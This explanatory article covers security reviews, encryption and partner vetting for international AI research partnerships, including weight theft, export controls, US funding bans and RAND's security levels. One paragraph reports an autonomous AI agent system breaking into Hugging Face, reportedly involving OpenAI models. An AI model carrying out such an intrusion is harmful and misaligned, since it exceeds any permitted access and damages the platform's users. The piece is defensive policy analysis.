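# Security reviews and encryption requirements for international AI research partnerships

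## What partners in an AI project share, and what could be stolen

In an international AI research partnership, laboratories, universities, companies or governments in different countries develop or test artificial intelligence together. The partners exchange things that outsiders may want to steal, above all model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. Governments and funders guard against theft in two main ways. A security review is a required check of a partner, a project or its computer systems before sharing begins and again when circumstances change. An encryption requirement obliges partners to scramble what they store or send, so that only someone with the right key can read it.

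No single law or treaty yet requires both security reviews and encryption for shared AI development. Partners work out their duties from export control law, funders' conditions, data-protection rules and their contracts with one another.

### Four forms of partnership

Co-authored university research is the least formal kind of partnership. Researchers at several universities work on one publication and share drafts, code and results. A large current example is the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose writers work at Oxford, Toronto, Carnegie Mellon, Maastricht and elsewhere, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reviews existing evidence, so its writers mostly had to exchange drafts and comments. For a co-authored experiment, they would also share code, data and often a copy of a model.

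In a jointly funded project, a consortium takes money from one or more governments and divides up the work. For example, OpenEuroLLM brings together about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres to build language models for Europe's languages, partly with European Union money. The partners intend to publish the models, so stealing the finished weights would be pointless, but they still have to protect passwords and licensed data.

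A shared supercomputer holds code and data from many groups. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is funded by the EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, and by German public money. Research groups across Europe apply for time on it, and a group from another country that wins time puts its code and data on hardware that a German institution operates.

Government institutes also test companies' models before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.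 That is sensible for testing, but a leak could release a model without the protections of its public version. Participation is voluntary, and CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes.

CAISI's agreements are between one government and companies from the same country. International agreements take the form of memoranda between institutes. Britain and Australia agreed one in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists aims that include sharing best practice for testing and information on emerging capabilities and risks. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* adds research findings. Australia had reached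 a similar understanding with Canada in March, set out in the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). Even findings can be sensitive, since a report on how testers got past a model's safeguards also shows readers how to do it.

### What encryption does, and where it stops

Encryption scrambles data using a key, in effect a long secret number, and the right key unscrambles it. How well this protects the data depends on where they are.

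Data *at rest* are stored on a disk or in the cloud. A thief who copies an encrypted disk without the key cannot read the data. Data *in transit* are moving across a network, and encryption stops anyone tapping the line from reading them. End-to-end encryption is the strict version, in which no company or server along the route can decrypt the data.

Data *in use* are hard to protect because ordinary processors compute on decrypted data. When a laboratory runs its model on a partner's computer, the weights and inputs are readable in that machine's memory, where the operator, or an intruder with the operator's access, can copy them. Anyone who sends text to a model on someone else's machine takes a similar risk. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) described how attackers had stolen prompts, the text that users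 send to a model, from three companies that run models for others. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to such companies, responded by removing 125 connection points from the group eligible for its "Zero Data Retention" option. Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use by running the computation inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

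Partners in different countries also need to agree on a key without sending it over the line they distrust, which public-key cryptography lets them do. Each partner generates a pair of keys, publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. Software typically encrypts a large file with a new one-time key, then encrypts that short key with the recipient's public key. The holder of the private key can also sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since.

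Security then depends on the private keys. Anyone who obtains one, by burglary or by court order, can read what it protects. Key custody refers to who holds the keys and in which country.

### What the partners share

The assets differ a good deal in how well encryption protects them and in what the owner can do after a leak.

| Shared asset | Can the owner undo a leak? | Could encryption prevent it? |
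|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes in storage and on the network; only partly while the model runs |
| Training code | No, though the owner can change any passwords in it | Yes in storage and on the network; not on a machine where someone is working on it |
| Research ideas | No | Only in files and messages; people remember what they read |
| Datasets | No | Yes in storage and on the network; only partly during computation |
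| Computing access | Mostly, by cancelling the account | No; the defence is checking who logs in |
| Access to an unreleased model | Partly; the owner can close the account, but answers already collected stay collected | No; a user has to be able to read the answers |

Of these assets, weights hold the most value for their size. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The research organisation RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), argued that a thief could in some cases use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". The thief would still need suitable computers and people who can run them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary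 could strip out a stolen model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale, and that theft by a rival country could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

Bengio and colleagues explain that when developers deliberately publish a model's weights, nobody can reverse the release. Hosting sites can take the model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The same would be true of a stolen model once the thief passed it on.

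Training code and research ideas are less useful to a thief, because code goes out of date and a rival who learns of a promising method still has to make it work. But once a competitor learns a method, the owner cannot undo the loss, and methods tend to leak through suppliers as well as laboratories. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in spring 2026. The attackers had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source software library that many companies use. The Next Web reported in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) that the stolen data might include the methods leading developers use to train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, but it is unknown whether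 any method reached a competitor. Encrypted storage is weak protection against this kind of attack, because malicious code inside a company's own software can run where the data are already readable.

A leaked dataset may also contain information about people outside the project. Patients' diagnoses, for example, can't be changed after a leak the way a hospital can change a stolen password.

Criminals steal computing access by breaking into accounts and reselling the use of language models, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Google's threat intelligence group and its subsidiary Mandiant found that the bills could reach $100,000 in a day and that some organisations had lost $1 million in all, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險* ("Beware of AI security risks"). The owner can stop the charges by cancelling the credentials, but cannot retrieve any files the criminals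 copied using the same login.

Testing partnerships share access to unreleased models, and outsiders have reportedly gained such access in at least one case. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced a limited test release. SiliconANGLE (2026), following Bloomberg, reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside evaluation contractor. Fortune (2026) also reported that a contractor was part of the route. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. There is no sign that the group obtained the weights. Encryption would not have prevented the access, because the system would have decrypted the model's answers for anyone logged in as the contractor.

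People with access to a model can also copy some of its capabilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The practice is often legitimate, but Just Security describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used fraudulent accounts and evaded the target companies' defences. The size of the loss is uncertain because it is hard to measure from outside how much capability a campaign transfers.

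### Who might take it

Criminals mostly want money, so they resell computing access or steal data that somebody will pay for. They tend to attack the partner or supplier with the weakest defences.

States have more patience and larger budgets, and they may want the model itself. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Companies are also at a disadvantage because they lack governments' classified intelligence on threats. RAND's five security levels range from protection against amateurs (SL1) to protection against the most capable states (SL5).

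Insiders are employees, students or contractors who already have permission to open the files. A partner organisation acting in bad faith has similar access. It joins the project, receives the material the agreement promises, and passes it to a company or government that the other partners would have refused to share it with.

Encryption works against people who lack the key. Criminals and foreign intelligence services usually have to steal the key or find a way around it, but an insider or a dishonest partner has it from the first day because the work requires it. The useful measures against insiders and dishonest partners are checking people and organisations before sharing begins and limiting how much any one of them can open, which is the basic case for requiring reviews as well as encryption.

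A newer kind of intruder is an AI system. In July 2026 one broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers around the world share models and datasets. Hugging Face said an autonomous agent system carried out the attack from end to end. According to DW, OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were involved, including one it had not yet released. Reviewing how a partner contains its own models might have caught this risk, but reviewing only its ownership and funding would not have.

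### What has been stolen so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety, since a victim may not notice that its weights were copied and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

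Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials. In its first notice, the company reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and a day later they used that access to reach the machines and run their own workload. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that the intruders gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". 林 reported more specifically that Fireworks had confirmed unauthorised access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers.

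If that account is right, the finding of December 2025 needs qualifying. The incident was still not the theft of a leading model, because the weights were incomplete and belonged to customers of a hosting company. For research partnerships, how the intruders got in may matter more than what they took. They came in through a supplier's supplier, which a review of Fireworks alone could easily have missed.

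Courts have dealt with the theft of other kinds of AI secrets. In the best-known case, a jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The material concerned the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models in its data centres. In 2023 Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train its own large models, according to Business Today (2026).

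In August the judge threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, and prosecutors had shown links only to Chinese technology companies (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On September 1 he was sentenced to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

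The copying took place inside one company in one country, and that company detected it and testified about it. Even so, prosecutors could not prove who was meant to benefit, and the punishment came about three years after Ding started his own company. In a cross-border partnership, it would usually be harder to detect copying, obtain testimony, prove who was meant to benefit, and punish the copying promptly.

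### Export control and the research exclusion

Export control is the law that most directly affects sharing. It requires a company or university to get a government licence before transferring certain technology to certain countries, organisations or people. Emailing controlled design files to a colleague abroad counts as an export, and giving that colleague remote access to them can also count.

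Under US law, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who works in a laboratory in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This is called a *deemed export*, and it may need a licence, just as a shipment would. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. A research group with members from six countries may therefore have to check, for each controlled item, which members may see it.

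Most university research is intended for open publication, so the *fundamental research exclusion* leaves it outside most export controls. The reasoning is that a licence serves little purpose for results that anyone will soon be able to read. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so confidential code or weights that a company brings into an AI partnership can remain controlled. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by accepting restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A university that agrees to keep a joint project's results secret to satisfy a cautious partner may then need export licences for work that needed none before.

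## Reviewing foreign partners before a project starts

A partner review starts from the people and organisations that will receive a technology, whereas export control starts from the technology and its destination. Before a project begins, a university, laboratory or funder finds out who employs the prospective partner, who funds their work and what they could do with the results. It then approves the project, approves it with conditions or rejects it. These decisions depend heavily on judgement, but in 2026 US agencies began replacing some of that judgement with bans on working with any organisation on an official list.

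### How a review works

One of the most detailed public procedures comes from NIST, the US standards agency. *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025) offers it as guidance that American government laboratories, universities and companies can adapt to their own work. A standing team led by a scientist carries out the reviews. The other core members specialise in international agreements, export control, computer security and counterintelligence.

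A request to work with an organisation from a "country of concern" triggers a collaboration review. The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making and research, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries of concern. Strouse and colleagues regard a project with a single foreign partner as riskier than one with many. A single partner may be trying to fill a gap in its own country's military technology, and the American researchers may fill it without realising.

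The team first asks the partner to disclose past and present employers, other formal posts, funding sources, and any membership of a foreign talent recruitment programme, through which a government rewards scientists for bringing it their expertise. It then compares the answers with CVs, publication records and search results. The team gives an active post more weight than an old degree. It also gives a graduate degree more weight than an undergraduate one, because graduate students are more likely to have worked on a university's defence research.

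Strouse and colleagues rate a past agreement with a "malign" talent programme, meaning one that encourages the improper transfer of research, as a medium risk, but they rate a failure to disclose a tie as a high risk. Researchers with an awkward history therefore have a reason to be open about it, provided they trust the team not to reject them outright. The guidance is stricter on some funding and recommends avoiding certain foreign scholarships altogether, such as those from the China Scholarship Council, which pays for many Chinese students to study abroad.

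The team next checks whether the partner appears on restricted-party lists, which are government lists of organisations with which dealings are limited or banned. The US government combines several of these in its Consolidated Screening List. Strouse and colleagues also point reviewers to an Australian think tank's tracker of Chinese defence universities and to Canada's list of research organisations of concern.

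Matching names is difficult because an organisation may appear on a list while its parent company or subsidiary does not, a buyer in a country of concern may order through an American address, and different people can have the same name. Software can speed up the search, but Strouse and colleagues want reviewers to check any serious finding against the original record rather than rely on a generated summary.

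The reviewers also rate how sensitive the technology is. They consider its military uses, its commercial value, whether export controls apply and whether a rival state is known to want it. Strouse and colleagues name AI among the fields that rival states target, along with quantum technology, semiconductors and autonomous systems. They also use technology readiness levels, which run from fundamental research (1) to early adoption (9). Research at level 1 is low risk, while work above level 4 is high risk because it is closer to military use.

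The items shared in an AI partnership can span most of that scale. A theoretical paper about training would probably rate low, but a finished model's weights would rate high because whoever receives them can use them immediately. Partners would probably do better to rate each item they plan to share than to give the whole project one rating.

### From ratings to a decision

The team rates the technology, the organisation and the individual separately, using a matrix of warning signs. It includes these:

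| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Basic research with no export control concerns | Military uses in the longer term | Military uses in the nearer term; rival states are seeking it |
| Organisation | No troubling foreign ties; strong protection for its technology | Past troubling ties; limited foreign ownership | Current troubling ties; substantial foreign ownership |
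| Individual | Disclosures that the team has confirmed | Past work with universities in a country of concern; incomplete forms | Current work with such universities; deliberate deception |

The project's initial rating is the highest of the three ratings. If the technology and the organisation are medium risks and the individual is a high risk, the project starts as a high risk. A partner's clean record therefore cannot offset a high-risk technology. Interest from rival states is a sign of high risk, so much AI research could start with a high rating whoever the partner is. The team would then learn little about the partner from the rating.

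Strouse and colleagues deliberately leave points and weights out of their risk matrix because they think people would start to work towards the score. They accept that ratings will therefore vary with the reviewer's experience and thoroughness. Some warning signs also appear in two columns, so a documented cybersecurity breach, for example, can count as either a medium or a high risk.

After the first rating, the team can set conditions, which the guidance calls mitigations. It may require security training, monitor the partner's network activity more closely, schedule the next review sooner, ask an outside funder to approve the foreign participation, or isolate the most sensitive part of the work. Conditions can lower the rating by one level at most, unless they completely remove the cause of the concern.

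Suppose an American laboratory wants a foreign university to test an unreleased language model, and the team rates the technology as high risk. The laboratory could keep the weights and give the university a monitored account. That might lower the project's risk rating to medium, but could not lower it to low.

Even after a high rating, the team still has to judge whether the benefit to the organisation outweighs the risk. It tries to reach a consensus on one of three outcomes ("concur", "concur with provisos" or "non-concur"). If it approves a project on conditions, the sponsoring researcher and their managers have to accept and carry out those conditions. Before refusing a project, the team lead has to consult the organisation's leadership.

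Appeals go up the same chain of command. At NIST, a researcher can contest a refusal through the team lead, who reports to a senior official every two weeks. The foreign partner is in a weaker position and may never learn the reason for a rejection. Strouse and colleagues recommend restricting access to the records, and one of the markings they suggest excludes foreign nationals.

Approval lasts for a limited time. The team reviews guest researchers at least once a year, and sooner if their funding, employer, research plan or visa status changes. Strouse and colleagues suggest the same interval for funded projects and advise reviewers to treat each review as new, so that they do not automatically repeat an earlier approval. In AI projects, the partners may move to a much more capable model before the next review is due. Treating a new model as a change that triggers a review could reduce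 that gap.

If any of the authors come from a country of concern, a collaboration goes through a second review before it publishes its results. The authors, their employers or their funding may have changed since the project started. The organisation can block a paper that contains export-controlled information, advances a rival's military technology or has an author with clear ties to a malign talent programme.

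US universities should be careful about copying this step, because they can lose the fundamental research exclusion if they agree to restrict publication on national security grounds.

### Who decides in other countries

NIST's procedure leaves much of the decision to the institution that wants the partnership. Other governments divide the work differently, but all those compared here name AI as a sensitive or critical technology somewhere in their rules.

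| | Who decides | What triggers a review | Where AI is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The institution, and then the funder | A funding proposal, or a partner from a country of concern | The 2024 federal list of critical and emerging technologies |
| Canada | Federal granting agencies | A grant application to advance a listed technology | AI and big data are together one of 11 sensitive research areas |
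| United Kingdom | The university for partnerships; the Foreign Office for many incoming researchers | The university's own concerns; an application to study or do research in a sensitive subject | One of 17 sectors in the 2021 investment-screening law |
| European Union | Universities and funders, under national rules | Varies from country to country | One of the four highest-risk fields in a 2023 Commission list |
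| Australia | The university, with some powers for ministers and export officials | The university's own checks; certain foreign agreements; transfers of controlled technology | The 2023 list of critical technologies |

Canada has the most mechanical of these rules. Under the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, its granting agencies have since May 2024 refused a grant if the research aims to advance a listed technology and someone working on it has a current affiliation with, or support from, a listed organisation. A researcher with such an affiliation can still win a grant in an unlisted field. Using existing AI software, as a biologist might, does not count as advancing AI. The rule requires much less judgement than NIST's matrix and excludes fewer projects than a ban on listed partners in every field would.

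British universities make their own decisions about partnerships. The government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, set up in 2021, advises them on national security risks but cannot veto a partnership. The government has more control over people coming into the country. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), the Foreign Office vets many foreign nationals who want to do postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects. Citizens of the EU and several allied countries are exempt, but applicants who need an ATAS certificate cannot get a visa without one. A collaborator who stays abroad and logs in remotely needs no visa, so ATAS does not cover one of the most common ways of sharing an AI model.

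The EU's main instrument is a non-binding recommendation that national governments adopted in the Council in May 2024. It encourages universities and funders to assess their own vulnerabilities, the research field, the partner's country and the partner organisation before an international project starts. The recommendation applies to all foreign countries without singling any out, whereas American reviewers start from a list of four countries. The Council also asked the European Commission to set up a centre of expertise on research security, which could spare small universities from investigating every foreign laboratory themselves.

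Australian universities do much of their own checking, under guidelines they drew up with the government. A 2020 law allows the foreign minister to cancel public universities' agreements with foreign governments and with foreign universities that lack autonomy from their governments. Under changes to defence trade law, with penalties from March 2025, people in Australia need a permit before they pass certain controlled technology to a foreign national there. This requirement closely resembles the American deemed export rule and has exemptions for fundamental research and for dealings with Britain and the United States.

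A project with members in several of these places may need several approvals, and an approval in one country does not bind the authorities in another.

### How US funders moved from reviews to bans

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the main funders of basic research at American universities, introduced a framework for case-by-case review called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). It tried the framework first on quantum research. Reviewers considered whether a researcher held a post with a restricted organisation or had failed to disclose posts or funding, and whether the work had foreseeable national security uses. According to a comparison of federal criteria by Utah State University, the criteria for this kind of review included four restricted-party lists but not co-authorship. If reviewers found a problem, NSF could agree on safeguards with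 the university and still fund the project.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, tightened its research security rules in early 2026. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, announced a new research security memorandum in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. In March the department issued a new decision matrix, the criteria its officials use to review research proposals being considered for an award. According to Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*, the department now bans the use of its money for fundamental research with organisations on any of thirteen US government lists, up from four. The ban also covers people who work for those organisations and equipment that comes from them.

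The Pentagon still reviews a researcher's history case by case. If a senior researcher has taken money from a country of concern in the past five years, the department requires mitigation but does not automatically refuse the grant. It applies the same rule if the researcher has published with someone who now works for a listed organisation. A paper can therefore count against an American professor because a student who co-wrote it in Michigan later took a job at a listed university. Michigan State advises its staff to cite the institution where the student did the work, not the student's current employer.

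On July 8, 2026, NSF announced that it planned to stop funding research done in collaboration with organisations on US restricted lists or with their employees. In a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the agency concluded that mitigation was "not sufficient" for projects involving these organisations. Senior researchers on an NSF grant would also have to give up any post with a listed organisation, and any research support from one, for as long as the grant lasted. They and their universities would have to certify that they complied when they submitted a proposal, and a false certification could bring penalties. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described the change as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

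Universities have disagreed about how many lists NSF attached in the letter's Appendix A, but twelve is the better-supported number. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* both give twelve. The University of Maryland's *U.S. Restricted Parties Lists* gives thirteen for both NSF and the Pentagon, which suggests that Maryland applied the Pentagon's figure to both agencies. Either count is a poor guide to how many partners the ban would exclude, because the lists come from seven departments and agencies that update them separately.

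Accounts of the ban's reach also differ. A news report relayed in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* described it as covering "nearly all Chinese research institutions". RPI told its researchers that the ban depends on whether an organisation is listed, not on its country alone. RPI's examples of listed universities include the Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. The lists contain hundreds of Chinese institutions, including leading universities and national laboratories, so the ban would be very broad in practice even though it does not cover all of China.

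NSF planned to introduce the ban during the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026, when its new grant guidance or procurement policy took effect. But Georgia Tech's *Foreign Influence* gave staff October 1 as the effective date, and the University of South Alabama's *Research Security and Export Controls* reported that NSF had already begun applying the restrictions in some reviews.

### The wider fight over federal grants

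In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for grants across the federal government. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the rules would, among other things, limit federal money for international collaboration, have political appointees approve grants, and let agencies end active grants when their priorities change.

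The clause on China would go further than a ban on listed organisations. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred scientists from using NASA's money for bilateral projects with China. The OMB rule would in effect extend that restriction to every federal agency, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarises reporting by the Washington Post. Listed and unlisted Chinese universities would then be treated much the same, leaving reviewers little to decide.

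The public sent in nearly half a million comments on the rule. The Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88 percent negative, though people who dislike a rule are more likely to comment. OMB had planned to put the rule into effect in October, but Congress froze it until December 11, 2026, in a stopgap funding bill.

In November NSF dropped its plan to align its grant rules with OMB's, as van Deelen reported. Its draft guidance kept narrower restrictions on international partnerships, which were still in dispute on December 4. In *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, McKenzie (2026) described the proposal as a watered-down version of the earlier changes. Research organisations warned that it could still complicate compliance for universities and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

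Some members of Congress want to put a ban into law, which would make the ban harder for a later administration to drop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill drafted in May, would prohibit some federally funded collaborations with certain foreign organisations.

### Are bans better than reviews?

The main advantage of a ban is that it is easy to understand, because a researcher only has to check whether a partner is on a list. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised NSF's ban as clear and as a model for other agencies, according to 胡 (2026), in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* ("NSF's ban on China-related entities seriously damages US-China scientific cooperation"), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper. NSF also argued that matching the Pentagon's approach would make the rules more consistent and cut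 paperwork.

Bans also take less staff time. Checking a name takes minutes, while a NIST-style review occupies several specialists, the researcher and the researcher's managers. A ban also doesn't depend on how persuasive an applicant is. In a case-by-case review, the institution that wants the grant helps to judge the risk, and a persuasive scientist may convince colleagues that the benefits are worth the risk.

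A listed organisation may get around a ban by working through an unlisted subsidiary, or its staff may take second posts at a university with a clean record. A list also contains only organisations that officials have already noticed. A reviewer who asks who pays for the work may find the link to a listed organisation, so even a funder with a ban needs some of the disclosure and checks used in a review.

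Another weakness of NSF's ban is that the agency's letter does not define "collaboration." RPI advises researchers to assume that the word covers writing papers together and sharing unpublished results, data or software as part of a joint effort. In *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, the law firm Steptoe adds that visiting scholars and large projects with many institutions might also count. The firm thinks NSF could also apply the ban to purchases of ordinary research tools from listed companies, but it is less certain of this.

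The lack of a definition of "collaboration" is a practical problem for AI researchers. Baidu, a Chinese technology company on one of the lists, publishes AI models that anyone can download. Downloading a model hardly seems like collaboration, but it might count as collaboration if an American group reports a flaw in the model and works with Baidu's engineers to fix it. A cautious university may well tell its researchers not to reply to Baidu's engineers, even if the flaw is a safety problem.

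A June 2026 amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives shows that "data sharing or processing" can be defined. It would exclude the use of data, publications and software that are lawfully available to everyone. Downloading this material would therefore be exempt, but exchanges with engineers might not be.

Critics also object that the government drew up the lists for other purposes. 胡 points out that the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) keeps those companies out of the military supply chain, and the communications regulator's list restricts products on the American market. None of them forbids joint research. UCSF, a medical university in California, likewise tells its researchers that the lists rest on different laws and carry different restrictions.

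This objection is fair for some of the lists, but weaker than 胡 suggests. NSF also included the 1286 list, which 胡 does not mention. The Pentagon uses it to name foreign institutions whose conduct raises national security concerns, particularly around research collaboration and technology transfer, according to the University of Maryland. If any list is a sensible basis for a research ban, it is this one. Congress has also made the 1260H list more relevant to research by widening its definition of a Chinese military company to include research partnerships in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU).

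Lists can also be wrong, or at least hard to defend in court. The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does contract research for drug makers, to the 1260H list in June 2026. The company sued, and in August a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from enforcing the designation. The University of South Alabama reported that the Pentagon announced the company's removal on November 10. Unlike a large company, a university department that has lost an American partner probably can't afford that kind of lawsuit, and the partner has no review team to appeal to because nobody reviewed the partnership.

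### How many harmless partners a screen catches

Harmful partnerships are probably rare, which makes any screen less accurate than it looks. The following numbers are illustrative because nobody has published reliable figures.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 proposed partnerships would do serious harm, and a screen catches 90 percent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 45 harmful partnerships and about 497 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve flags is correct. It misses the other five harmful partnerships.

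The low success rate is due more to the rarity of harmful partnerships than to a bad screen. If 500 of the 10,000 partnerships were harmful, about half of the same screen's flags would be correct. With only 50 harmful partnerships, nearly a third would be correct if the screen wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless partnerships instead of 5 percent. This is a good reason to screen narrowly, as Canada does when it requires both a sensitive technology and a listed affiliation.

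A funder can refuse all 542 partnerships, as it would under a ban, or have reviewers examine each one. Suppose the reviewers clear nine in ten of the harmless partnerships and one in ten of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful partnerships stopped | Harmful partnerships that go ahead | Harmless partnerships refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything flagged | 45 | 5 | About 497 |
| Review everything flagged | About 40 | About 10 | About 50 |

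The ban stops four or five more harmful partnerships than the reviews do, but it also blocks nearly 450 more harmless ones. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, the ban is the better policy only if a harmful partnership does at least 100 times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

That may well be true for the weights of a leading AI model, which are expensive to produce and impossible to recover after a leak, but it is much harder to believe of a theoretical paper that will be published anyway. On these numbers, a ban makes sense for a short list of assets whose loss would be severe and permanent, and case-by-case review makes sense for most other research. NSF's July plan would have treated the paper and the weights alike if the partner was on a list.

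## Minimum security levels for shared models, code and computers

A university with no troubling ties may still keep a model's weights on a server that nobody has updated for a year, and a check of its staff and funding would miss the problem. Model owners and funders therefore also need to review a partner's systems, to test whether its computers, buildings and staff procedures could resist a specified class of attacker.

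Reviewers begin by deciding what they are protecting and from whom. They then identify every place a copy will be stored, because a laboratory that guards its model weights well gains little if a partner leaves a copy on an ordinary file server. Finally, they compare the partner's defences with what the attacker they have in mind could do, first on paper and then by hiring people to try to break in.

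Partner reviews and systems reviews both cover staff. Partner reviewers want to know whether a researcher is secretly working for someone else, while systems reviewers assume that somebody might be and work out how much that person could copy before anyone noticed.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the most widely used scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND generally placed the defence against a method in the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RAND's estimates of what each class of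 attacker can spend.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Attacker's rough resources | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access limits, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a management system, outside security reviews |
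| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state support | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

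Each level includes the requirements of all lower levels. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights. Heavy spending on one kind of defence cannot make up for a gap in another, so a laboratory with excellent software security is still easy to steal from if its server room is unlocked.

For partnerships, the biggest step is from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. A partner's researchers become insiders once they have access to the weights, but the owner did not hire them and cannot dismiss them, so a partner whose staff can reach valuable weights should meet at least SL3. RAND expects an organisation at SL3 to have a supply chain about as secure as the organisation itself, and it makes sense to hold a partner with a copy of the model to the same standard.

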